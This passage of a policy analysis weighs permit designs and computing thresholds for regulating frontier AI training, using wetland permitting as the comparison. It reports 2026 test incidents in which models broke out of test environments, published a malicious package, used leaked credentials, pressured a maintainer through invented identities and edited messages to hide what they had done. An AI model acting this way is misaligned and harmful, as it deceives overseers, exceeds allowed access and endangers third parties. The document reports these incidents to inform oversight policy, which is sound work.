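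*AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) scored American agencies on measures such as expertise, risk assessment and enforcement against powerful companies. EPA scored highest by a wide margin, and the Department of Defense, which contains the Army Corps, was also in the top 5%. The scores cover whole agencies, not their wetland work specifically, and the team meant them as a guide to what is worth studying, not as endorsements.

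### Where frontier training belongs in the table

Frontier training belongs in the bottom right, where harm and variance are both high and the default is a specific permit. The harm is high because one model could help someone make a biological weapon, or escape its developer's control. The variance is high because most runs don't produce such a model, and outsiders can't easily tell beforehand which ones will.

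Anthropic (2026) gives some evidence of this variance. After its models broke into outside systems during tests, the company built simulations of similar situations. In one simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The company is unsure how far these figures apply to the real world. Still, models from one developer differed greatly, and its audits before release had not revealed misconduct this severe.

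Most frontier training runs are routine, but the criterion in the table is the spread of outcomes, and a category in which 999 runs are harmless and one is disastrous has high variance. Suppose that developers carry out 500 frontier runs a year and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a dangerous model. Each run looks safe, but the chance of at least one dangerous model in the year is about 39%. The Clean Water Act's test for cumulative harm guards against assessing each activity only in isolation.

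The objector is right about some runs. A developer that repeats a known recipe at a scale it has already used, and has tested the earlier result, knows roughly what it will get. Such runs could reasonably go ahead under a general authorization. This reasoning does not cover runs that are much larger than earlier ones or use a new method.

### Seven reasons to relax the rule

Biber and Ruhl list seven reasons to give an activity more of the features of a general permit than the table suggests.

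| Reason to relax | Does it apply to frontier training? |
|---|---|
| Specific permits would keep out small businesses | Barely, since few small firms can afford a frontier run |
| The agency has no real need for new information about each case | No |
| Tailoring terms to each case is unnecessary or impracticable | Partly, because officials may be unable to tell runs apart in advance |
| Political resistance could undermine any regulation | Yes, at least in the United States |
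| The enforcement benefits are unnecessary or cost too much | No |
| Public participation and other checks on officials are unnecessary or impracticable | Partly, because trade secrets limit what the public can see |
| The burden on the agency or on companies would be too great | Not for notices, possibly for full reviews |

Political resistance is the reason that most clearly applies to frontier AI. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made frontier developers submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties, and the state adopted lighter duties a year later. But Biber and Ruhl warn against relying on a single reason, especially if it is politics. Since one reason plainly applies and a few partly do, the rule supports something lighter than a full licence but much stricter than self-certification, such as case-by-case notification with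 some power to object.

### What carries over from the wetlands

Wetland permitting and frontier AI training are alike mostly in how people behave around a permit. In both, the party that wants to go ahead knows the most about the project, and self-certification also lets it decide whether the project qualifies. That party can be wrong without being dishonest, as when a builder doesn't know about a protected mussel downstream.

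Anthropic went about seven months without knowing that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems during a test in January 2026. The company's first search, of roughly 141,000 test transcripts, missed the incident. Staff found it only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. In the spring, the company could have sincerely certified that no such incident had happened.

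Violations are harder to detect in AI training than in wetlands. Officials rely on other people to report wetland violations, and a neighbour can see a bulldozer. Passers-by can't see a training run, and outsiders normally notice one only when the model reaches their own systems.

A category that officials define in advance also tends to cover cases they did not have in mind. Legal Planet's *Of Pipelines, Protests, and General Permits* (2016) accepts a general permit for an electric line that serves a neighbourhood and needs one pole in a wetland, but disputes that an oil pipeline hundreds of miles long counts as small. Permit 12 covered both at the time. An authorization that suited this year's training runs could likewise cover a run ten times larger, or one using a method that officials had never seen when they wrote it.

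### A handful of developers

Agencies usually use general permits because they would otherwise have to issue a large number of individual ones. Biber and Ruhl's *General Permits and the Regulation of Greenhouse Gases* recommends them for an air pollution programme that might otherwise have needed permits for up to six million sources. *Comment on The Permit Power Revisited* (2016), by the former senior EPA officials Benn and Fewell, reports that about 684,500 polluters in EPA's water pollution programme use general permits and about 46,700 have individual ones. EPA and the states still have a long-standing backlog of individual permits, and a major polluter can wait up to five years for a renewal.

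Frontier AI training would involve far fewer applicants than wetland permitting. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten frontier AI companies in the United States. If ten companies each filed 50 notices a year, the regulator would receive 500, or 2% of the number the Army Corps reviews each year. The saving in review work that justifies a general permit would therefore be small, which favours case-by-case notification.

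But because there would be so few users, any AI regulator would also know who was self-certifying, unlike the Corps with its non-reporting permits. Benn and Fewell think general-permit holders escape enforcement more easily because there are so many of them, and AI developers wouldn't have that advantage.

Ball and Ramakrishnan draw a different conclusion from the same fact. They would regulate companies instead of models, using something like yearly spending on AI research to decide which companies are covered. The rules would address matters such as insider threats, which aren't tied to any single training run. Examiners who visited a company regularly might learn of a run without being notified. Notification could be combined with company-wide supervision, but it would then add less.

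### Harm that nobody can restore

A wetland regulator can tolerate a fair number of failures, because most damage under general permits happens in small increments and officials have time to notice a trend and tighten the rules. Negotiation, late permits and restoration elsewhere suit this kind of harm, but they don't help once thieves have copied a model's weights. When one failure can be catastrophic, a regulator needs to act beforehand and have the power to refuse permission.

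The contrast isn't complete, because AI risk can also build up. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, a developer that compares every run with the one before may find little added risk each time. The Corps does something similar when it counts only the harm that one permit adds in five years. The uncertainty that worries Carpenter weakens the case for a licence, because officials who can't estimate the odds of a disaster have no firm basis for refusing or approving a run.

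### Officials who are still learning

Army Corps staff can survey a marsh, measure the fill and compare it with thousands of others, but officials who review AI training have nothing comparable. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, and are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. The paper proposes starting with broad principles and close oversight, building up the regulator quickly, and adding specific rules as it learns.

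European officials are at that stage. Earlier in 2026, 40 of the 140 people in the European Commission's AI Office worked on safety, according to Pisonero Hernández (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). That is four to eight people for each American frontier company, not counting developers elsewhere. In July, Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the EU would expand its capacity to evaluate models and aims to have the added capacity running by 2027 (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*).

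When officials are inexperienced, notification is a better start than a general authorization with self-certification. Officials need more foresight to write a general authorization, because they must set its conditions before any run begins. An official who can't judge a run may add little by reviewing it, but notification lets officials ask about one run, see how the model turns out, and ask better questions about the next. For the same reason, notification is a better start than licensing, which would require confident decisions from the first day.

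### Harm during testing

The Corps can usually review the plan for a shopping centre before the project does any damage. But an AI model can do harm before its developer sells it, and several did so during safety tests in 2026.

One case occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the filters that normally block hacking. In 10 runs, models went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

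In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the code. When somebody publicly questioned the code, the model edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no real-world harm but said several cases had come close to causing it.

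Anthropic's four incidents went further. The company had told its models that the tests had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In another incident, a research model that Anthropic had built for internal use stopped when it realised that its targets were real, though it carried on in most of Anthropic's reruns.

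Notice of the training runs probably wouldn't have prevented any of this. AISI had set up its own test and didn't expect the result, and Anthropic's audits had also missed the danger. An isolated test network would have helped more. That condition suits every developer, so a general authorization could impose it as easily as a licence could. Notice would help if it had to cover planned tests as well as training, because inspectors would then know when and where to check that the network was isolated.

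The European response shows the drawback of learning about incidents late. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their first incidents in July. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by early December the Commission was still assessing the replies and preparing formal investigations, which could begin that month or be delayed until January.

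The Commission's jurisdiction is also unclear. According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the cases raise the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape a test environment. Lawyers have argued that the Act's research exemption covers testing, but people familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A rule that expressly covered training and testing would avoid this dispute under either general authorizations or case-by-case notification.

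### Permissions that outlast the models

Nationwide permits last up to five years, and the Corps took more than three years to replace permit 26. Anthropic's incidents began with an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and continued through Opus 4.7 to Mythos 5. By the time of its assessment, the company was already testing Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and a five-year authorization issued that January would still have had more than four years left.

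AISI's practice shows how such a permission can become outdated. It had long let models use the open internet in hacking tests because the risk seemed acceptable with earlier models. It now admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". AISI is an expert body and could have withdrawn the permission quickly, since it had granted it to itself. A regulator that had to propose new terms, take comments and defend the terms in court would be slower to correct such a mistake.

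The speed of AI development also favours notice with a short deadline over long reviews. At the Corps' pace for individual permits, a model could be out of date before its developer was allowed to train it. The alternative is a general authorization that expires every few months, but officials would need regular information about what developers were doing to update its terms sensibly.

### Objections to advance notice

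Like other permit duties, a notice requirement could favour established companies over newcomers, though the expense is unlikely to be the obstacle. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Even if a notice cost $1 million to prepare, many times the Corps' highest estimate for an individual permit, it would add only half a percent to a $200 million project. That is also too little to discourage careless developers, although Biber and Ruhl note that paperwork can screen out harmful projects of little value. Uncertainty would hurt a newcomer more than the expense, and a standard form with a fixed deadline would reduce that uncertainty. The disadvantage to newcomers would become serious if the trigger stayed the same while computing got cheaper, because the duty would then fall on firms far behind the frontier.

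Secrecy is a harder problem because a notice might describe a company's training plans and security, which rivals and foreign spies would like to read. The regulator does not need the weights or the training code, however, and there are ways to protect the rest. Members of the European Commission's scientific panel have signed confidentiality declarations. Anthropic has agreed to let METR read its transcripts and to let employees share confidential information with METR's investigators. But researchers could check the Galveston permits only because they could obtain the files, and outsiders could not check confidential notices that way.

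The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that officials would probably misuse pre-release approval to punish companies that are out of political favour, and that this danger is greater for a product people use to express themselves. The events of June 2026 give this argument some support, and the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the resulting system voluntary "in name only".

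The government did this without a notification law, however, so the lack of one is no protection. A statute with published grounds, a deadline and court review would leave officials less room for favouritism than they had in June. The objection still has some force, because officials would learn of a run when the company is easiest to pressure, after it has paid for computing capacity and before it has anything to sell. Requiring notice without giving officials a power to refuse is the option least open to abuse, but also the least effective against a dangerous run.

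Unlike a landowner who wants to fill a wetland, an AI developer can move its project to another country, and a foreign competitor may owe no notice at all. A notice with a 30-day deadline need not delay training, because the 30 days can run while the company prepares its data and waits for its chips. A licence that took as long as an individual wetland permit would take about eight months, and only binding foreign rivals too would fully solve that problem. Anthropic supports a "coordinated, verifiable" approach to the pace of frontier development, although a coordinated slowdown could also protect the lead of a company already in front. Without an agreement that binds rivals, a government can at least remove the incentive to move abroad by applying the duty to the company, wherever it trains, or to the sale of the model in its own market.

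## Can a computing threshold separate dangerous training runs from the rest?

A computing threshold cannot separate dangerous training runs from the rest by itself. Training computation roughly predicts a model's overall capability but poorly predicts any particular dangerous ability, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve. However, a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. Either design needs a dividing line. Under a general authorization, the line would mark the runs that are too large for the standing terms, much as an acreage limit sends large fills to individual review. Under case-by-case notification, it would mark the runs that a developer must report.

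### Counting the computation

The usual way to estimate the computation used in a training run, set out in the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, is to multiply four numbers: the number of chips, the number of seconds they run, the top speed of each chip, and the share of that speed the chips achieve, called utilisation. Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, put it between 20% and 60% for language models and found that the largest runs usually last two to four months.

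Suppose a developer plans to run 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 60 days at 40% utilisation. An H100 can do at most 989 trillion operations a second, and 60 days is 5,184,000 seconds:

50,000 × 5,184,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP

This run would just exceed the American threshold of 10^26 operations. It would come to about 5 × 10^25 at 20% utilisation and about 1.5 × 10^26 at 60%, so whether it crosses the threshold depends on utilisation, the least certain of the four numbers.

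A developer can also estimate training compute from the model's design. For many language models, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with a trillion weights, trained on 17 trillion tokens, would need about 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators ask for both estimates, because a large gap between them suggests a mistake or a false report.

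Developers decide all of these inputs when they plan a run, so they can make the estimate before it starts. Erben and colleagues suggest a first notice three to four weeks before training, when the company decides how much computing capacity to give the run, and fuller reports once training ends. That date may be hard to meet, since they estimate that developers become reasonably certain of crossing the threshold only one to three weeks beforehand. They warn that an early notice would contain little information about risk.

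The European Commission accepts estimates of training compute within a 30% margin of error, so a run honestly estimated at 9 × 10^24 floating-point operations could exceed the European threshold of 10^25.

The hard part of applying a threshold is deciding which computation counts. Developers often train on synthetic data, which is text written by another model. The Commission counts the computation used to generate this data, including samples the developer throws away, unless the data are public. It leaves out safety tests and failed experiments. Erben and colleagues would generally leave out synthetic data as well, partly because an auditor would struggle to tell which model wrote a dataset. The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill, counts later training such as fine-tuning but doesn't mention synthetic data. If a developer spent 7 × 10^25 FLOP on training and 4 × 10^25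 on private synthetic data, the total would exceed 10^26 by the Commission's method, but the developer could argue that the total was below 10^26 under the bill.

### How many models cross the line

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 public models that it estimated were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it could not rule out. Only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI called the Claude figure speculative. Many developers don't publish their totals, so Epoch AI often infers them from test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A regulator that received no notices from developers would have to make similar guesses.

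Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how these numbers will grow. They projected the world's total AI computation, assumed that 30% to 40% of it goes into training models for release, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. When they applied the method to 2020 through 2023, all the actual counts fell within its 90% ranges.

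| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP, median (90% range) | Models above 10^26 FLOP, median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is a separate forecast that starts from spending on the largest training run and reaches a similar result. It projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030.

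These totals are cumulative. The medians in the table imply about 17 new models above 10^26 during 2026 and 34 during 2028. For the European threshold, the figures are 32 and 48. A regulator could read that many notices, but fully reviewing 48 models a year would strain an office as small as the Commission's.

Both forecasts count only publicly known models, and Epoch AI counts a model and its later-trained versions as one. A notification duty that covered every large run, including experiments and models for internal use, could produce far more notices. Lee's figures show that one data centre can already do many runs above the European threshold each month.

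### Why size is a weak guide to danger

Epoch AI's list includes a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco and several video generators, none of which is an obvious catastrophic risk. It leaves out OpenAI's o3-mini, which Epoch AI thinks fell below 10^25. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1 came out. They add that nothing in the research literature identifies 10^26 as the point where catastrophic risk begins.

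o3-mini fits a wider trend. Developers keep finding better data, designs and training methods, so a given ability takes less computation each year, and a fixed threshold leaves out increasingly capable models. Models that use more computation can also disappoint. Many people saw OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as a letdown when it came out in February 2025, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, although Epoch AI estimates that it took about 70% more computation than GPT-4o.

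Training after the main run has become more important. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at usually about 1% of the main run's computation and at most about 14%. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported estimates that all training after the main run took 10% to 20% of the total, and many observers expected the share to rise. The gain in ability can be much larger than these shares suggest. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after the main run can help as much as using 5 to 20 times the training computation, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP might perform like one trained with up to 2 × 10^26.

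Erben and colleagues examined a technique in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. On a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the technique used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, some 80,000 times less, and raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. The average gain was small, but they warn that low-compute techniques of this kind can greatly improve one particular ability, which is a concern if that ability is dangerous.

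Some of a model's ability now depends on how much computation it uses when it runs. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a problem before answering, and it does better on many tasks when it has more time. A count of training computation leaves out this later computation. With enough chips, a thief could also get more out of a stolen model than its developer saw in testing.

A small model can also be trained on the answers of a large one, a method called distillation, and pick up abilities that came from the large model's training. The Commission does not count the computing used to train the large model towards the small one's total. If one company built both, officials probably know about the large model already, but they may never hear of a small model trained on the answers of somebody else's model. Erben and colleagues considered counting the training behind such helper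 models, but concluded that nobody can reliably measure how much it adds to the new model's abilities.

A similar gap exists when one company modifies another's model. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission's guidelines give the second company a provider's duties only if the modification significantly changes the model. The usual sign of a significant change is that the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. Some later training uses so little computation that a company could change what a model can do and stay far below a third.

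Finally, a developer can combine the products of several runs that are each below the threshold but together exceed it. The regulator has to decide whether to add up their computation, as the Army Corps had to decide about pipeline crossings. The Commission adds up the computation behind weights merged into one model. For some combinations, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, because combining models tends not to create abilities that none of them had. They concede that this could leave some computation uncounted, but had seen no evidence that developers were doing it to avoid the rules.

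### The defence: a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that computation is a crude measure of risk. They argue that a threshold should only identify models that deserve a closer look, and that tests of the model should then decide which precautions are necessary. A first filter has to be easy to apply and available early. Estimates of risk, tests of abilities and the number of users would indicate danger better, but nobody has them before training. Training runs that use more computation also cost more, so a high threshold spares small firms, and cloud companies can help check how much computation a developer uses without seeing the model's design.

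In the same year, the computer scientist Sara Hooker criticized computing thresholds. According to Heim and Koessler, she questioned whether training computation is a good stand-in for risk and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. They replied that she had identified real difficulties but had misdescribed the existing rules, which mostly used thresholds to trigger notice and scrutiny.

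Events have favoured Hooker on whether computation is a good stand-in for risk. OpenAI released o1 within months, and other leading companies soon copied its approach. Lennart Heim himself co-authored the 2025 study by Erben and colleagues, which finds that the link between the computation used in the main training run and a model's abilities has weakened. Erben and colleagues still consider computation the best measure available before deployment, but they recommend using it more narrowly, to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time rather than to mark a fixed level of ability.

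Hooker's warning about obsolescence has proved partly right. Erben and colleagues thought the European threshold already covered older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and advised raising it tenfold. However, lawmakers have kept writing computing thresholds into new laws and bills, usually alongside a financial test. The largest runs still stand out, given the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI measures.

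Treating the threshold as a first filter is easier to defend when it covers harmless models than when it misses dangerous ones. The developer of a harmless model files a notice, and officials set the notice aside after a brief look. But if the threshold leaves out a dangerous model, the later tests never happen, because nobody has a reason to ask for them. A higher threshold covers fewer harmless models but is more likely to miss a dangerous one.

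Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could raise its computing thresholds but not lower them, even if better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computation. The department would review the thresholds at least every two years. At the current pace, the largest training run would grow about 25-fold in that time. Erben and colleagues suggest two reviews a year.

Another option is a threshold that moves with the frontier. Kumar and Manning studied a rule covering every new model within a factor of ten of the largest so far. With Grok 4 as the largest known run, the threshold would now be about 5 × 10^25 operations. Their median forecast is that the rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, which would make staffing easier to plan. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer because a rival trains a larger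 one. Developers would also need the regulator to publish the current threshold, because companies often keep the size of their runs secret.

### Other ways to draw the line

| Trigger | Could officials apply it before training? | What it adds to a computing threshold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's size or spending | Yes, from company accounts | Small but capable models from large developers | Does not say which runs to report, and misses efficient newcomers |
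| Measured abilities | Only by using earlier models | Capable models of any size | The most relevant tests come after training |
| Planned use in AI research | Yes, if the developer discloses its plans | Small models that a company keeps for its own researchers | Depends on stated intentions, and could cover almost every frontier model |

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a trigger based on the company, such as its spending. A large developer would know it was covered without first settling whether synthetic data or a restarted run counts toward a computing threshold, and it would gain nothing by trimming a run to stay below one. States that adopted the same spending figure would also cover the same companies, whereas states that adopted the same computing threshold might count computation differently.

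The largest developers are easy to identify this way. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of the 2026 spending presumably paid for serving customers rather than development, but the scale leaves little doubt that Anthropic is among the largest developers. Officials would not have to rely entirely on company accounts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes outside estimates of the computing capacity that five leading developers use.

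The FRONTIER Act combines a computing threshold with tests of revenue and spending. Its main duties would fall on companies that had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The strictest duties would start at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A company must also have trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP. The duties would therefore not apply to a developer that spends billions on many smaller models, or to a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell yet.

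A developer's spending also doesn't show which of its hundreds of computations it should report. A regulator could use spending to choose the companies and then apply a lower computing threshold to their runs. That would cover more models like o3-mini without burdening small firms, but it would still miss a newcomer that spent little because it learned from other companies' models.

Measured abilities are the most direct trigger, but Belfield notes that the measurements often come too late. Forecasts are of limited help because, as Erben and colleagues report, computation can predict average performance across many tasks but does not reliably predict performance on any single task, and a dangerous ability may involve only one task.

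A regulator could partly avoid the delay by testing the previous model. If a developer's current model already gives real help with making a biological weapon, the developer would have to give notice of its next training run, whatever the size. This would work when abilities grow gradually from one model to the next, but it would fail for a sudden jump or for a company's first capable model.

A trigger based on use in AI research would address a different problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer using a model above the threshold to discover a more efficient design, then using that design to train a new model below the threshold. The new model could be more capable than the first, and might discover another design. They ask whether the law should cover such models because of their origin, and how it should weigh the contribution of human researchers or smaller models. These questions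 would be hard to answer from a company's records.

If developers had to give notice whenever they planned to train a model for AI research, officials would not need to trace a model's ancestry. But any general model that writes good code is useful for AI research, and a company can decide to use it that way after training ends. The trigger would cover almost everything the leading developers train if officials read it broadly, and would depend on the company's stated intentions if they read it narrowly. Officials could more easily verify that a finished model has access to the company's research code and computers, but by then the weights would already exist.

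## Which design would catch more dangerous training runs?

Case-by-case notification would catch more dangerous training runs than a general authorization with self-certification, provided officials answer notices in time and can recognise danger in them. If they mostly fail at both, the two designs catch about the same number. The calculation below illustrates how well officials must do both for notification to catch more. Its numbers are hypothetical because nobody has measured the inputs for AI.

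A design "catches" a dangerous run if somebody recognises the danger in time and stops the run, changes it or contains the model. Calculating which design would catch more dangerous runs requires five probabilities.

| Input | Meaning | Illustrative value | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | The developer recognises the danger and acts on it | 0.6 | Anthropic missed a break-in by its own model for about seven months |
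| a | An audit finds the danger in time | 0.05 | Army Corps districts aim to inspect 5% to 10% of permits a year |
| f | A developer that missed the danger still files a notice | 0.9 | Food makers notified the FDA of about 40% of ingredients when notice was voluntary |
| t | The regulator answers before the clock runs out | 0.8 | Army Corps reviews averaged 55 days against a 45-day clock |
| q | The reviewer sees the danger and acts on it | 0.5 | The FTC intervened in close to 90% of the worst dialysis mergers, with one number to guide it |

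Under a general authorization, the share of dangerous runs caught is:

s + (1 − s)a

Under notification, it is:

s + (1 − s)ftq

In an example with 100 dangerous runs, developers recognise 60 under either design, which leaves 40. Under a general authorization, audits find 5% of those 40, or two, for a total of 62 caught. Under notification, developers file notices for 36 of the 40. The regulator answers about 29 of these in time, and reviewers see the danger in half of those, or about 14, for a total of 74 caught.

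Suppose the office is overstretched and answers only 30% of notices in time (t = 0.3), spotting the danger in only 20% of those (q = 0.2). Reviewers then catch about two of the 40, and the total falls to 62. Notification adds nothing, although developers file just as many notices as before.

### Varying the inputs

| Change to the illustrative values | General authorization catches | Notification catches |
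|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 74 |
| s falls to 0.3 | 34 | 55 |
| s rises to 0.9 | 91 | 94 |
| a rises to 0.4 | 76 | 74 |
| f falls to 0.5 | 62 | 68 |
| t falls to 0.3 | 62 | 65 |
| q falls to 0.2 | 62 | 66 |
| q rises to 0.8 | 62 | 83 |
| t falls to 0.3 and q to 0.2 | 62 | 62 |

The developer's own judgement, s, has the largest effect on how many dangerous runs either design catches, but it does not affect which design catches more. Notification catches more whenever ftq is greater than a, and s only changes how much that difference matters. Voluntary commitments work mainly by improving developers' judgement. Six American companies signed a set of these commitments at the White House on 29 September 2026, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. If such commitments made developers nearly perfect judges of their own runs, the choice between the two designs would hardly matter.

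Because f, t and q are multiplied together, halving any one of them has the same effect. Notification can keep its advantage when only one input is low. With the others unchanged, for example, q could fall to 0.07 before the advantage disappeared. Notification is much more likely to lose its advantage if two inputs fall together, and t and q probably would, since an office that is short of experts will answer late and review notifications poorly.

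The general authorization catches more dangerous runs if audits are good enough. With the illustrative values, a would have to exceed 0.36, far above anything the Corps has managed. Examiners who work inside the companies might reach that level. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes outside assessors with employee-level access, who might reach it too. But a regulator with people inside the companies would know about the runs anyway, so this is hardly self-certification as the Corps practises it.

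The overstretched case is also a little unfair to notification because it lowers the reviewers' skill but not the auditors', although both would probably come from the same small pool of experts. Suppose auditors reach 10% of runs in time and are as good as reviewers at spotting danger. Then a equals 0.1 × q, and q drops out of the comparison. Notification catches more dangerous runs if officials answer more than 10% of runs in time, however poor their judgement. With t at 0.3 and q at 0.2, it catches about one more run in 100.

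A government can also audit under notification, and the notices give auditors a list to choose from. If that list doubles the audit rate to 0.1, notification with audits catches 77 of every 100 dangerous runs under the illustrative values and 66 if the office is overstretched.

### When the same developer misses the danger and writes the notice

Filing and review probably depend on whether the developer saw the danger, but the formula treats them as independent of it. A developer that thinks a run is harmless is more likely to decide that it needs no notice, and any notice it does file will not mention a danger it has not seen.

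In 1937 an American company's own laboratory cleared a liquid form of a common drug after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes that regulators approve frontier AI models much as they certify aircraft. If the company had been required to notify a regulator, it would have reported three passed tests. A good reviewer might still have asked why there was no toxicity test, so a reviewer who works from the developer's own account is at a disadvantage but may still catch some dangers.

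Suppose developers file for 90% of dangerous runs overall, including all of those they recognise as dangerous but only 75% of those they misjudge. Suppose also that reviewers spot 50% of dangerous runs overall, including 70% of those where the developer has described the danger but only 20% of the rest. If filing and detection are linked in this way, notification catches 65 dangerous runs in 100, rather than the 74 it would catch without the link. It loses most of its advantage over general authorization, even though the overall filing and detection rates are unchanged.

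*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses a similar duty for researchers to register their plans in advance. According to the paper, registration would mainly prevent accidental violations, the kind that matters here. It would also leave deliberate violators with fewer excuses, since anyone who avoided registering would plainly have broken a rule. But the paper acknowledges that the effects of research are inherently hard to predict, which limits q. It suggests automating the first screening, which would help t.

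Some developers may recognise a danger and go ahead anyway, perhaps because a rival is close behind. That lowers s, which covers only developers that act on the dangers they see. If ten of the 60 went ahead, the general authorization would catch 53 runs and notification 68, as long as those developers still filed honest notices, though the developers most determined to proceed are the least likely to file them.

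### Careless developers and deterred ones

Developers who expect a reviewer to check their work may check it less carefully themselves. With the illustrative values, s could fall a long way under notification, from 0.6 to about 0.41, before the general authorization caught more dangerous runs. But if the developer's mistakes carry over into the notice, as in the calculation above, s could fall only to about 0.57. With the overstretched office, any drop in s makes notification the worse design, because the office catches too little to make up for developers' reliance on it.

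The effect could also go the other way. Merger review seems to have discouraged some of the worst deals, and a developer that must describe its security to an official before a run may fix it first. If this raised s to 0.7, notification would catch 81 runs. No wetland study measures either effect, and the merger evidence concerns companies that understood what officials would object to. AI developers often won't know this, so deterrence would probably be weaker.

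### The cost of delaying safe runs

Major model releases came about every 110 days in 2024, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), which cites Epoch AI. A 45-day wait would take up about two-fifths of that interval. Filing early would shorten the delay. With a 30-day waiting period, a notice sent three weeks before the run was ready would delay it by nine days.

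Suppose again that developers carry out 500 frontier runs a year and that one in a thousand is dangerous, or one every two years. With the illustrative values, notification catches 12.4 more of every 100 dangerous runs than general authorization does, which is one extra catch about every 16 years. Under notification, all 500 runs wait nine days. If each day of delay costs a developer $1 million, the delays cost $4.5 billion a year, or about $73 billion for each extra dangerous run caught. If false alarms also lead reviewers to hold ten safe runs a year for another 60 days each, the cost per extra catch rises to about $82 billion.

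Whether $73 billion is worth paying depends on the danger. A pandemic caused by an engineered virus could do far more damage than that, while a break-in at one company would normally do far less. With the overstretched office, the figure is more than $5 trillion, because the delay costs the same but the office catches almost no dangerous runs.

Making only the riskiest runs wait costs much less. If officials can identify the 25 of the 500 runs that account for 80% of the danger, making those 25 wait costs $225 million a year, or about $4.5 billion for each extra dangerous run caught. This is the main argument for combining the two designs, and it depends on officials being able to tell which runs are riskiest.

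### A combined design

In a combined design, developers would report every frontier run and wait for an answer on the riskiest ones. The rest would go ahead under published terms that developers certify they meet. The calculation below assumes that the riskiest runs can't start until officials answer, so t becomes 1, and that the reports allow an audit rate of 0.1 in both groups.

| Design | Caught per 100 dangerous runs | Caught by an overstretched office | Runs that wait, out of 500 |
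|---|---|---|---|
| General authorization | 62 | 62 | 0 |
| Notification with a deadline | 74 | 62 | 500 |
| Notification with a deadline, plus audits | 77 | 66 | 500 |
| Combined, with 80% of the danger in the waiting group | 77 | 69 | 25 |
| Combined, with 40% of the danger in the waiting group | 70 | 67 | 25 |

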